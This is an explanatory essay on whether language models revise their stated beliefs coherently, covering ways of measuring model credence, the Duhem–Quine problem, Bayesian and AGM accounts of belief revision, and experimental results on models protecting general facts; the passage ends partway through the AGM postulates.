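# Do AI systems revise their stated beliefs coherently, or only accommodate new evidence?

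## What a stated belief is, and what counts as revising it

Belief revision is the study of how a body of beliefs should change when new information contradicts part of it. Philosophers and logicians developed it for idealised reasoners, and its classical theory dates from 1985. It now has a practical side because of large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word and now used to answer questions in conversation. When a user gives such a model a fact that conflicts with its previous answer, the model will often produce a reply that incorporates the fact. It is harder than it looks to tell whether that reply is a reasonable change of view or only a way of removing the conflict.

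Suppose a model says three things about a laboratory sample: that pure naphthalene (the stuff of old-fashioned mothballs) melts at about 80 °C, that the sample is pure naphthalene, and that the thermometer is accurate. The user then reports that the sample melted at 74 °C, going by that thermometer. The three statements together imply a reading near 80 °C, so something has to give. The model might reply in any of these ways:

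- Pure naphthalene melts at about 74 °C, not 80 °C.
- The sample is not pure.
- The thermometer reads too low.
- Something interfered with the measurement.

All four restore consistency, so consistency alone can't distinguish between them, but a chemist would not think them equally good. Impurities usually lower a melting point, so an impure sample is an obvious possibility, while the figure of 80 °C is supported by many earlier measurements. This example is an illustration and does not come from an experiment on any model.

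The claim about naphthalene yields a prediction for this sample on this thermometer only if we assume that the sample is pure and the thermometer is accurate. Assumptions that a claim needs before it yields a prediction are called auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, a speaker can always keep the claim by giving up one of these assumptions instead.

### Reading a stated belief

A model's stated belief is what it asserts, or the probability it gives, when someone asks. The phrase makes no claim about an inner state. Even so, researchers have several ways to find out what a stated belief is:

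- They can take the assertion. The model writes "the sample is pure", and that counts as the belief.
- They can ask for a percentage, and the model writes "90%".
- They can look at the probability of the next words. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, so a researcher with access to these numbers can ask "Is the sample pure?" and see how much falls on "yes".
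- They can have a second model read the reply and score how strongly it endorses the claim. This suits long answers in free text.

These readings can disagree simply because a model can express doubt in more than one way. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, imagine a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. It might give the title a probability of 80% as the next words, or it might give the title 100% and then add "I am 80% sure of it". Token probabilities alone would suggest moderate confidence in the first case and complete certainty in the second. Always using the same measure does not help much, because nobody knows whether a given model expresses its doubts in its probabilities or in its words. If a second model judges the confidence of an answer, it has to interpret how much doubt "the sample should be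 fine" expresses, and another judge may interpret it differently.

Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that a model picks its words at random, weighted by probability, so any single percentage it writes is one of several it might have written. Asking a hundred times and counting the answers avoids this problem, but the count depends on the temperature, which the user sets and which makes the word probabilities more or less even. Keeling and Street grant that the temperature used in training is a non-arbitrary choice. Token probabilities also shift when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. They think there is a real possibility that published measurements of models' confidence are generally false, even if models do have confidence.

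Later evidence is more encouraging, at least for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a certain player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would score higher. Some questions asked for a probability and most for a decision. For each case, the researchers inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability these models stated in answer to one question had more than 90% of the predictive power of the degree of belief inferred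 from all the other answers. Stated probabilities were markedly less predictive in weak models, which also often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was worded as a bet.

So for a strong model, a stated percentage seems to be a fair measure of its belief on yes-or-no questions of this kind. But Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions and didn't test how models revise their beliefs. A percentage can fit a model's other answers at one moment and still move the wrong way when the model gets new evidence.

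Researchers can also test a stated probability without claiming to know the true belief behind it. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how probable it is that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, ask it for a diagnostic decision. If the decisions track the patients' actual conditions more closely than the stated probabilities can explain, the decisions drew on information that the probabilities left out, and no rational agent could hold those probabilities and decide that way. Passing the test doesn't show that a model acts rationally on its stated probabilities, because a model that reported and acted at random would also pass.

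### Revising, updating and retraining

Revision is a change of stated belief in response to new information about the same situation. If the user had instead said, "I have just spilled camphor into the sample," the model should stop calling the sample pure, but nothing it said earlier would have been wrong. Logicians call this updating, which means changing beliefs because the world has changed. In the naphthalene example, the sample hasn't changed, and the 74 °C reading (if the user reports it correctly) shows that one of the earlier statements was wrong all along. The model can still say "it was pure this morning" after the spill, but not after revising its belief that the sample was pure.

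Developers can also change what a model says by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a conversation, the weights stay fixed and only the text given to the model changes, so the next conversation starts without the new information. Researchers who work on "model editing" try to insert single facts into the weights with a few steps of further training, and they often describe this as belief revision. Hase and colleagues question this. The procedure raises the probability of one output after one prompt, and they see no reason why that should lead the model to revise everything connected with it rationally, since neither a fixed body of text nor a fixed set of human ratings ever required the model to take in new information over time. When they trained a model from scratch on a partly artificial corpus and then edited it, the edits carried over poorly to related facts.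 An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes with no source or surrounding discussion, whereas a conversation has a speaker whom the model may have grounds to doubt.

Two conversations with the same model can start from different stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the rounds. A researcher who takes the "before" belief from one conversation and the "after" belief from another may therefore record a revision that never took place.

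### Accommodation, ad hoc and principled

Accommodating evidence means adjusting a set of beliefs to fit evidence one already has. This is not a fault in itself. All four replies about the naphthalene do it, and so does any scientist who explains an odd result after seeing it.

An accommodation is ad hoc when it removes the conflict but has no other support and makes no further prediction that anyone could check. "Something interfered" is a clear example. A principled revision follows from the model's earlier commitments and the evidence, and it constrains the model's later answers. The same sentence can be either ad hoc or principled. If the model had already reported that the thermometer showed 94 °C in boiling water at sea level, then "the thermometer reads too low" follows from that report, and the model should correct the thermometer's other readings too. If the model attributes this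 one result to a faulty thermometer but accepts the same thermometer's reading for the next sample, the reply was ad hoc, even if it sounded sensible.

Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The prior is the credence before the evidence, and the posterior is the credence after it. If a model puts the probability that the sample is pure at 90% before it is given the 74 °C reading and at 30% afterwards, its prior is 90% and its posterior is 30%. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. People often confuse it with the credence in the hypothesis, but the two can differ greatly. For example, if a prankster had swapped the thermometer for one that always shows 74 °C, a reading of 74 °C would be certain. The likelihood is therefore very high, but the reading gives little reason to believe that a prankster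 swapped the thermometer.

### Whether norms of coherence apply to language models

Criticizing a model for revising its beliefs incoherently assumes that it ought to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) examine that assumption in *Are Language Models Rational?* A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms of rationality that apply to them, whereas a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether the norms apply to a language model depends on its training.

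Their argument depends on what belief is for. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but someone who falsely imagines that he is head chef at a French restaurant does nothing wrong. Even if a model's internal states represent the world after only its first round of training, on predicting text, their function is to help predict that text. A simple but false picture of the world would succeed if it predicted the text well, so these states are not beliefs. They also don't have to be coherent, since the training text often contradicts itself and a faithful model of it would too.

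Developers train most chat models further by having people rate their answers and adjusting the weights towards answers that rate well. Hofweber and colleagues say that where raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for. The world contains no contradictions, so a system that aims at truth about it should not contradict itself. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to rewarding truth.

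The authors define a model's degree of belief, or credence, using token probabilities. They use the model's possible replies to the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim. The credence in p is the total probability of replies that assent ("yes", "sure", "indeed") divided by the total probability of replies that either assent or dissent. If assent gets 60%, dissent 20% and evasive replies the rest, the credence is 75%. The definition deliberately does not force the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 100%, because a believer can fail at this, and a definition that ruled out the failure would hide it. To explain why the credences should add up, the authors borrow the philosopher James Joyce's argument that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is closer to the truth however the world turns out.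 A system that aims at truth therefore has reason to avoid credences that break these laws.

Keeling and Street reject this kind of formula because it counts only "yes" and "no" and ignores "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. If a model put 95% of its probability on "probably" and the rest on "yes", the formula would treat it as certain. Hofweber and colleagues leave such phrases out because they want to check whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence, which they couldn't do if those expressions were part of how credence is defined. That is a good reason to keep the two separate, but the formula still gives the wrong credence in this example.

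Hofweber and colleagues are more cautious about revision over time. They hold that coherence at a given moment is a norm for truth-trained models, but that norms for responding to evidence do not yet apply, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. On their view, retraining and editing change a model from outside, and the norms apply only to the resulting state. This seems to overlook ordinary conversation. They count what humans learn from other people in conversation as evidence, and a user who reports a reading of 74 °C is at least offering the model something of that sort.

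### The view that models only produce text

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a language model's words have no meaning. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. The paper generalises from such cases that marks and sounds could mean anything, and that only the intentions and beliefs of speakers tie them to one interpretation. It holds that a language model has no such intentions, because it processes numbered tokens and is trained to predict them. On this view, "the sample is pure" asserts nothing when a model produces it, so there is no stated belief for the evidence to contradict.

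A model starts with the same vector (a list of numbers) for the token "bat" whichever thing it refers to, but successive layers recompute that vector using the surrounding words, as Keeling and Street describe. This makes one step in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument weak, because they say that the model encodes "bat" in the same vector in either case. Their larger point, that any set of vectors admits many interpretations, does not depend on that step. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) addresses a blunter form of the same scepticism, that a bare model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences, and proposes conditions that an internal state would have to meet to count as a belief.

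Hase and colleagues discuss two positions in between. One is that a model simulates the many people who wrote its training text, so beliefs belong only to whichever character it is playing. The other is that a model is a kind of database, so the people who built it are at fault for any inconsistency.

Researchers can test revision without settling most of this. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers give a model's outputs a meaning (they call it "ersatz"), much as someone might read a sentence in an ant's trail, and that readers can gain knowledge this way. With that meaning, the three original statements and the 74 °C reading still cannot all be true, so anyone who accepts them all has at least one false belief. "Something interfered" still gives that person nothing to check. Whether one answer lets an observer predict the next is also a fact about outputs, and Smolin and Wilder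 say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

Calling a model irrational requires something like the argument of Hofweber and colleagues, and even they warn that a model trained for truth may contradict itself because it faithfully learned contradictory text. Researchers could rule this out only by controlling what the model learned from. To show that a model is insincere, saying one thing and believing another, a researcher needs access to its beliefs apart from what it states. Hofweber and colleagues' account of credence does not provide that access, because it relies on how the model answers questions.

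## Why any statement can be kept by changing others

The four replies to the 74 °C reading have a common logical structure. Let T be the claim that pure naphthalene melts at about 80 °C, and let A stand for the auxiliary assumptions, here that the sample is pure and the thermometer is accurate. The argument against them goes like this:

1. If T and A are both true, the thermometer will read about 80 °C. Call this prediction E.
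2. The thermometer reads 74 °C, so E is false.
3. Therefore T and A are not both true.

This argument is valid, but it only shows that T and A are not both true. T could be true and A false, T could be false and A true, or both could be false. If we split A into its two parts, the resulting three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, and the reading rules out only the one in which all three are true. With ten auxiliary assumptions instead of two, it would rule out one combination in 2,048.

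Step 2 also assumes that the user read the thermometer correctly and reported the number honestly. In a conversation, a language model has only the user's sentence as evidence of the reading, so it could keep both T and A by rejecting the report.

### Duhem's claim and Quine's

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. He wrote that a physicist can only test a whole group of hypotheses, and that when their prediction fails, the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". The psychologist Gershman (2019) notes in *How to never be wrong* that Duhem limited the claim to theoretical physics.

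The American philosopher W. V. Quine argues in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that our statements about the world, including those of geography, history, mathematics and logic, face experience "only as a corporate body". Any statement can be held true "if we make drastic enough adjustments elsewhere in the system". To keep a statement that an observation contradicts, someone could dismiss the observation as a hallucination or even change a law of logic. Quine also concludes that no statement is safe from revision. His example is a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of the excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true.

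People often call the two claims together the Duhem–Quine thesis, although Ariew (1984) argues in *The Duhem Thesis* that Duhem's own thesis is different. Duhem's claim is enough to show that a chemist could consistently blame either the sample or the thermometer. Quine's claim also allows a model to accept all three original statements and the 74 °C reading, and to change the logic so that they don't conflict. Few people would accept that reply, but their reason can't be that it fits into no system of beliefs.

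Quine thinks people have a "natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible" when they revise their beliefs. If an experience conflicted with our belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, we would probably give up that belief and a few related ones, and leave physics alone. He pictures beliefs about brick houses near the edge of the system, where it meets experience, and those of physics and logic near the centre. A statement is nearer the edge, in his sense, the more likely we would be in practice to choose it for revision. This describes what people do, and a separate argument would have to show that they are right to do it. Quine and J. S. Ullian returned to the picture in their 1970 book *The Web of Belief*. Logicians later made such preferences about what to revise precise as entrenchment rankings, which order beliefs by how reluctantly someone would give them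 up.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice faced this choice with the same theory, and a rescue that worked the first time failed the second time.

After Uranus was discovered in 1781, astronomers found that its orbit did not match the one they calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. Their calculation also assumed that they knew of every large body pulling on Uranus. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (Reynolds, 2018) recounts the two leading explanations by the 1840s: either gravity behaved unexpectedly so far from the Sun, or there was another planet beyond Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that an unseen planet could account for the irregularities, and in 1846 observers found Neptune through a telescope. Astronomers therefore kept Newton's law and rejected the auxiliary assumption.

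Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the calculations. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and it was moving 43 arc seconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) further than the pull of the known planets could explain. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it did not. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's law, explained the discrepancy precisely.

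Both rescues protected the same theory by dropping the same auxiliary assumption, and both gave astronomers something specific to look for. Vulcan was therefore a testable proposal, unlike a vague excuse that "something interfered". A rescue can be testable and have a good precedent but still be false. The reported sightings of Vulcan also show that a search for independent support can produce false support for a while.

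### Testing the auxiliary assumptions separately

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should try to refute their theories, but he accepted that they never test a hypothesis in isolation. In a passage Reynolds quotes, he said they should guess which part of the system is at fault, "perhaps helped by independent tests of some portions of the system". The astronomer Friedrich Bessel did something like this in the 1820s. He suggested that the pull of gravity on a body might depend on its chemical composition, which could have explained the behaviour of Uranus. He then tested the idea without involving Uranus, using pendulums made of different materials. He found no such effect and dropped the idea.

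A chemist can do the same with the thermometer. If it reads 100 °C in boiling water at sea level and agrees with a second thermometer at 74 °C, anyone who still blames it has to explain away two more results. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues more generally that scientists can measure how well auxiliary hypotheses have stood up to tests, just as they can for theories, and use the results to decide what to do. It claims that Popper's approach is as good as the probabilistic one in this respect.

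In a larger example from particle physics, two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva each found a signal in 2012 that looked like the Higgs boson, which physicists had sought for decades. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (Mättig and Stöltzner, 2018) describes how earlier experiments had narrowed the particle's possible mass. Direct searches had ruled out anything up to 114.4 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), and precision measurements of other particles had indirectly ruled out anything above 157 GeV. The new particle's mass was about 125 GeV. A sceptic who blamed faulty detectors would have had to explain why both went wrong in the same way, and why the error fell inside the range that other experiments had left open. Mättig and Stöltzner conclude that this tradition of precision experiments kept Duhem's problem "at bay".

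Separate tests do not remove the problem completely. The boiling-water test itself depends on assuming that the water is pure and the air pressure is normal. Duhem also said that a physicist can never be sure of having thought of every assumption. Still, separate tests make some ways of keeping a claim much harder to justify than others, which is often enough for a chemist.

Another reply disputes the word "any" in Quine's claim. Gershman names the philosophers Adolf Grünbaum and Larry Laudan among those who dispute the radical conclusions that some people draw from it. The objection is that logic guarantees only that we can keep T by denying A, since nothing in the failed prediction rules this out. But denying A doesn't explain why the thermometer read 74 °C. To explain that, we need another assumption, A′, which together with T leads us to expect the actual reading, and which we have some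 reason to believe. Logic doesn't guarantee that there is one. If the chemist has checked the thermometer, had the sample analysed and repeated the measurement in another laboratory, there may be no reasonable A′ left, in which case keeping T would be unreasonable, though still consistent.

### Dividing the blame by probability

Followers of the Bayesian approach, which treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability, think they can say how much blame each assumption deserves. Suppose the chemist's credence is 95% in T and 60% in A, and that the two are independent, so that learning about one would not change the credence in the other. Multiplying gives a prior for each of the four combinations. Suppose also that the 74 °C reading is impossible if T and A are both true, and equally likely in each of the other three cases. The reading then eliminates the first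 combination, and the other three keep their proportions but must now add up to 100%:

| Combination | Before the reading | After the reading |
|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 57% | 0% |
| T true, A false | 38% | 88% |
| T false, A true | 3% | 7% |
| T false, A false | 2% | 5% |

The credence in T falls only from 95% to 88%, because most of what remains is in the second row. The credence in A falls from 60% to 7%. So the chemist should now be almost certain that something is wrong with the sample or the thermometer, and should still believe that pure naphthalene melts at about 80 °C. Gershman gives a general formula, due to the philosopher Michael Strevens, which amounts to the following when T and A are independent:

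new credence in T = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A))

Here P(T) and P(A) are the priors. With the numbers above, this is 0.95 × 0.40 / 0.43, or 0.88.

The formula treats claims and auxiliary assumptions alike. If the chemist had started with 60% in T and 95% in A, the reading would have left 7% for T and 88% for A. Since the result depends on the priors, a critic can ask why the assumptions about the thermometer started at 60%. Gershman says that central hypotheses usually have more evidence behind them, which is true of the melting point of naphthalene, but someone can also start at 95% from mere stubbornness, and the formula will keep that belief just as high. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, objects that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against those who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and offers an alternative. Gershman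 uses the Bayesian account to explain why people who keep their beliefs against the evidence may be reasoning correctly from their priors, but he doesn't try to show that it is the right standard.

The result depends on how likely the reading is in each case, as well as on the priors. In the example, the reading was equally likely in all three remaining cases, which is rarely realistic. If naphthalene doesn't melt at 80 °C, it might melt at many other temperatures, and only a few of them would produce a reading of 74 °C from a pure sample and a good thermometer.

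The philosopher Jon Dorling showed in 1979 how much difference this can make, using the example of the Moon, which appeared to be speeding up very slowly. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and astronomers celebrated. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations now contradicted the theory. Astronomers regarded this as a minor embarrassment and blamed the assumption that physical influences on the Earth's rotation, such as friction from the tides, were too weak to matter.

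To see whether this was rational, Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, assigns a typical astronomer a credence of 90% in Newton's theory and 60% in the auxiliary assumption. He also estimates that only 2% of the astronomer's credence in rival theories went to ones that could explain an effect of this kind without dropping the auxiliary assumption. The table gives his results for these and other priors, together with the two versions of the naphthalene example:

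| Prior in T | Prior in A | Share of T's rivals that explain the result if A is true | Posterior in T | Posterior in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | all | 88% | 7% |
| 60% | 95% | all | 7% | 88% |
| 90% | 60% | 2% | 89.7% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% | 75% | 17% |
| 60% | 90% | 2% | 56% | 7% |

In the last two rows, the auxiliary assumption starts out more probable than the theory but still gets most of the blame. Giving up the theory would hardly help, because almost all its rivals can explain the result only if the auxiliary assumption is also false. Swapping the priors therefore shifts most of the blame to the theory only when its rivals can explain the result without giving up the auxiliary assumption. Dorling thinks this is often the case in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall, but they rose. Many plausible rival theories could easily explain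 the rise, so the failed prediction counted heavily against his theory.

A failed prediction can count in favour of a theory. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, but without such currents there would have been little reason to expect anything like it, and physicists took the result as strong support. The same can happen with the naphthalene. Suppose the prediction from T and A fails, and the reading is ten times as likely if T is true and A false as in either of the other two cases that remain. Then the credence in T rises from 95% to 99%.

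To judge whether a model has blamed the right statement, we therefore need to know both how confident it is in each statement and how likely it thinks the evidence would be under the alternatives. A model can reason correctly and still give up a well-supported claim if it knows of a good rival, or keep a doubtful one if it knows of none.

All these calculations also assume that the hypotheses being considered include the right one. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that Bayesian updating redistributes credence within a fixed set of hypotheses and does not reveal that the whole set is wrong. An astronomer who thought that Mercury's orbit must be due either to Vulcan or to measurement errors could have updated perfectly and become almost certain of a false explanation. Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking a statistical model separately,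 by comparing data simulated from it with the real data. If the two don't look alike, the statistician has to think of a new model, which Bayes' rule does not provide.

### An early test on language models

Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether models protect general facts the way Quine's picture suggests. They took one-sentence facts, such as "sharks live in oceans", from a collection of school science. For each fact, GPT-3.5 wrote a contrary observation ("I observed a shark living in a freshwater lake") and several possible explanations. Kim and Thorne selected and edited these by hand to produce 1,709 items, but did not check whether the explanations were scientifically sound.

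They used the items in three tasks:

- **Choosing an explanation.** The model sees the observation and two options. One flatly denies the general fact, and the other keeps it by mentioning a special condition or a mistake in the observation. The prompt asks which is the best explanation.
- **Choosing what to revise.** The options are now the general fact itself and a statement that there was no special condition or mistake. The prompt asks, "which option is more likely to be revised?"
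- **Drawing a conclusion.** The model sees the general fact, labelled "Hypothesis", and the observation, and writes a conclusion in its own words.

Kim and Thorne counted how often each of nine models spared the general fact. In the third task they were generous and counted any answer that did not completely reject the fact, or that mentioned some other condition. Their results for six of the models were:

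| Model | Choosing an explanation | Choosing what to revise | Drawing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83.7% | 23.2% | 15.0% |
| Phi-2 | 90.9% | 62.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 64.3% | 42.8% | 38.4% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Flan-T5-Base | 61.0% | 81.3% | 6.0% |

All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, so these percentages can't tell us how current models would do.

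GPT-4 kept the general fact in 79.5% of items when it chose an explanation, but in only 15.6% when it chose what to revise. The two tasks offer logically the same choice, because accepting "unusual asteroids were passing by" as the explanation means giving up "no unusual asteroids were passing by". Both tasks used the same items, so GPT-4 must have kept the fact in the first task and given it up in the second for at least 64% of them. Taken at face value, this is a large inconsistency. Kim and Thorne conclude that the models protect core knowledge when they explain an observation, but don't reliably treat it as special when they revise their beliefs.

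The wording could account for much of the gap, though. In the first task, the answer that keeps the fact is a ready-made explanation. To keep the fact in the second, the model has to pick a negative statement that nobody had made before, and recognise that revising it would restore the explanation. The other option contradicts the observation almost word for word. Given "I observed that the kidney is not located in the abdomen", GPT-4 chose to revise "Kidney is located in the abdomen" instead of "There is no misidentification or mistake in observation". A model that only looked for the sentence that contradicts the observation would make the same choice. Models might also read "more likely to be revised" as "more likely to be false", or as a question about what other people would change.

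From the smallest Flan-T5 model to the largest, the share of items in which the model spared the fact rose from 61% to 83% in the first task and fell from 81% to 7% in the second. The likelier explanation seems to be that the larger models followed the literal wording more closely. If scale had only changed how strongly they protected general facts, both shares should have moved in the same direction. Kim and Thorne did not try other wordings of the revision question, so their results can't settle this.

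The third task has a similar problem. A logic student given a hypothesis and an observation that contradicts it is supposed to conclude that the hypothesis is false. Kim and Thorne note that the GPT models and Phi-2 treated the task as a logic problem.

Ten people also did 100 items each, five people on each of the first two tasks. All five who chose explanations spared the general fact more than half of the time, and two of them did so in over 95 items. Of the five who chose what to revise, three spared it more than half of the time, and the other two still spared it more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. This suggests that the change of task affects people less than it affects these models. But five people per task is a very small sample, and because no one did both tasks, the experiment can't show whether any individual was consistent. People and models also agreed little on which facts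 to spare. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, averaged 0.12 between GPT-4 and the participants in the first task and 0.01 in the second.

Kim and Thorne sampled 125 items in which a model could keep a general fact by doubting the observation a user reported, and another 125 in which it could keep the fact by supposing some outside condition. In both tasks, models kept the fact more often when they could suppose an outside condition. Kim and Thorne had expected a reasoner with Quine's hierarchy to do the opposite, because they place a single observation even nearer the edge than an outside condition. Their explanation is that models are not used to denying statements in the prompt.

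Sparing the general fact is also probably not always the right answer. Quine put the theoretical statements of physics and logic at the centre of his system, and "sharks live in oceans" seems closer to his example of a statement near the edge, that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Some sharks do live in fresh water, so a person who reports one in a lake may be right. Other items contain no conflict. One pairs the observation that mercury is liquid at room temperature with the statement that a metal is "usually" solid at room temperature. Both are true, and no impurity is needed to explain the observation. Kim and Thorne warn against concluding that the models have an incorrect epistemology, since Quine's is only one theory among several.

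A model that attributed every unexpected result to a special condition would score 100% on the first two tasks, but it would also wrongly attribute Mercury's orbit to the planet Vulcan. To tell good judgment from a habit of protecting general facts, the items would need to include evidence about the auxiliary assumptions. One version of the naphthalene question could add that the thermometer read 94 °C in boiling water. Another could say that it read the correct 100 °C and that a laboratory had confirmed the sample's purity. A model with good judgment should attribute the result to the thermometer only in the first version.

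## The rules of minimal revision

The standard logical theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Its supporters usually present it as a theory of minimal revision, which says that someone who learns something new should give up as little as possible of what she believed. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes to legal codes, which raise a similar problem because repealing one provision achieves nothing if the others still imply it.

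AGM represents what someone believes as a belief set, K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from the others in it. No person or language model has worked out all those consequences. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore suggested interpreting K as the sentences someone is committed to, whether or not she has thought of them. Under this interpretation, a model that has stated that the sample is pure, the thermometer is accurate and naphthalene melts at 80 °C is already committed to the thermometer reading about 80 °C when the sample melts.

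Three operations change a belief set:

- Expansion (K + p) adds the sentence p and everything that now follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction (K ÷ p) removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision (K * p) adds p and removes whatever it must to stay consistent.

If the model simply expanded its beliefs with the 74 °C reading, it would contradict itself, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence whatever. It has to make room first. The Levi identity defines revision in this way, with ¬p for "not p":

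K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

### Choosing what to give up

Let T again be the claim that pure naphthalene melts at about 80 °C. Let S be "the sample is pure", M "the thermometer is accurate", and R the new report that the sample melted at 74 °C by that thermometer. Of the three old statements, the largest sets that fit R are:

- T and M, without S
- T and S, without M
- S and M, without T

Putting the missing statement back into any of these sets would restore the contradiction. Logicians call such sets remainders, and there is no purely logical reason to prefer one to another. In AGM, a selection function picks the best remainders, and the reasoner keeps only the statements common to all of them. If the model ranks the first two sets equally and above the third, it keeps T and concludes that something is wrong with the sample or the thermometer.

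Picking a single remainder every time may seem more economical, but it has an absurd result when K contains all its logical consequences. Suppose the model has no idea whether it is raining in Tokyo. Since it believes that the sample did not melt at 74 °C, it is committed to both "either the sample did not melt at 74 °C or it is raining in Tokyo" and "either the sample did not melt at 74 °C or it is not raining in Tokyo". It can't keep both, because together they rule out the new reading. But a remainder of K is as large as possible, so it always keeps one of them. When the model then accepts the reading, it gains a firm belief about whether it is raining in Tokyo.

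Gärdenfors proposed choosing which beliefs to give up by ranking them by how entrenched they are. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because giving up q means giving up p too. A conjunction is only as entrenched as its weaker part. Sentences outside the belief set K are at the bottom, and only logical truths are at the top. Gärdenfors thought that natural laws should generally rank above single facts because they explain more.

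If the model ranks S lowest, then M, then T, it gives up S and keeps the other two. If it knew that the thermometer had read too low in boiling water, it should instead rank M lowest and conclude that the thermometer is wrong. The ranking determines which belief the model gives up, but AGM gives little guidance on how to get one, as Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM*.

Two reasoners can state the same beliefs but rank them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it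 and Bob no longer does. A researcher who had asked a model only whether the party would support the subsidy and whether Ms Smith would vote for it could not predict which revision the model would make.

### The postulates

AGM also includes rules, called postulates, that any rational revision should satisfy. In the table, Cn(X) means everything that follows logically from X, ∈ means "is in", ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∧ means "and".

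| Postulate | In symbols | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | Accepting some statements but not what follows from them |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | Rejecting the new information |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | Adding anything that does not follow from the old beliefs together with p |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | Giving up a belief when p does not conflict with K |
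| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Ending in a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q | Letting the result depend on how someone words p |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Concluding more from p and q together than from revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | Concluding less from p and q together than from revising by p and then adding q, if q fits the revised beliefs |

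Some of these rules are sensible tests for a language model. For example, a model breaks Extensionality if it attributes a discrepancy to the sample when a user writes "it melted at 74 °C" but to the thermometer when she writes "74 °C is where it melted".

Success is harder to defend in conversation, where a user who reports a melting point of 7,400 °C has almost certainly made a typing error. Logicians have therefore developed versions of the theory in which the reasoner can reject new information. In Makinson's screened revision, the reasoner rejects any report that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. In selective revision, the reasoner can accept only part of a report, for example that the thermometer showed 74 °C but not that the sample was melting at the time.

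Contraction has postulates of its own. The result must be logically closed, contain nothing that was not in K (K ÷ p ⊆ K), and leave out p unless p is a logical truth. If K did not contain p, nothing changes (K ÷ p = K), and logically equivalent sentences give the same result. The remaining basic postulate, Recovery, is there to prevent unnecessary losses:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

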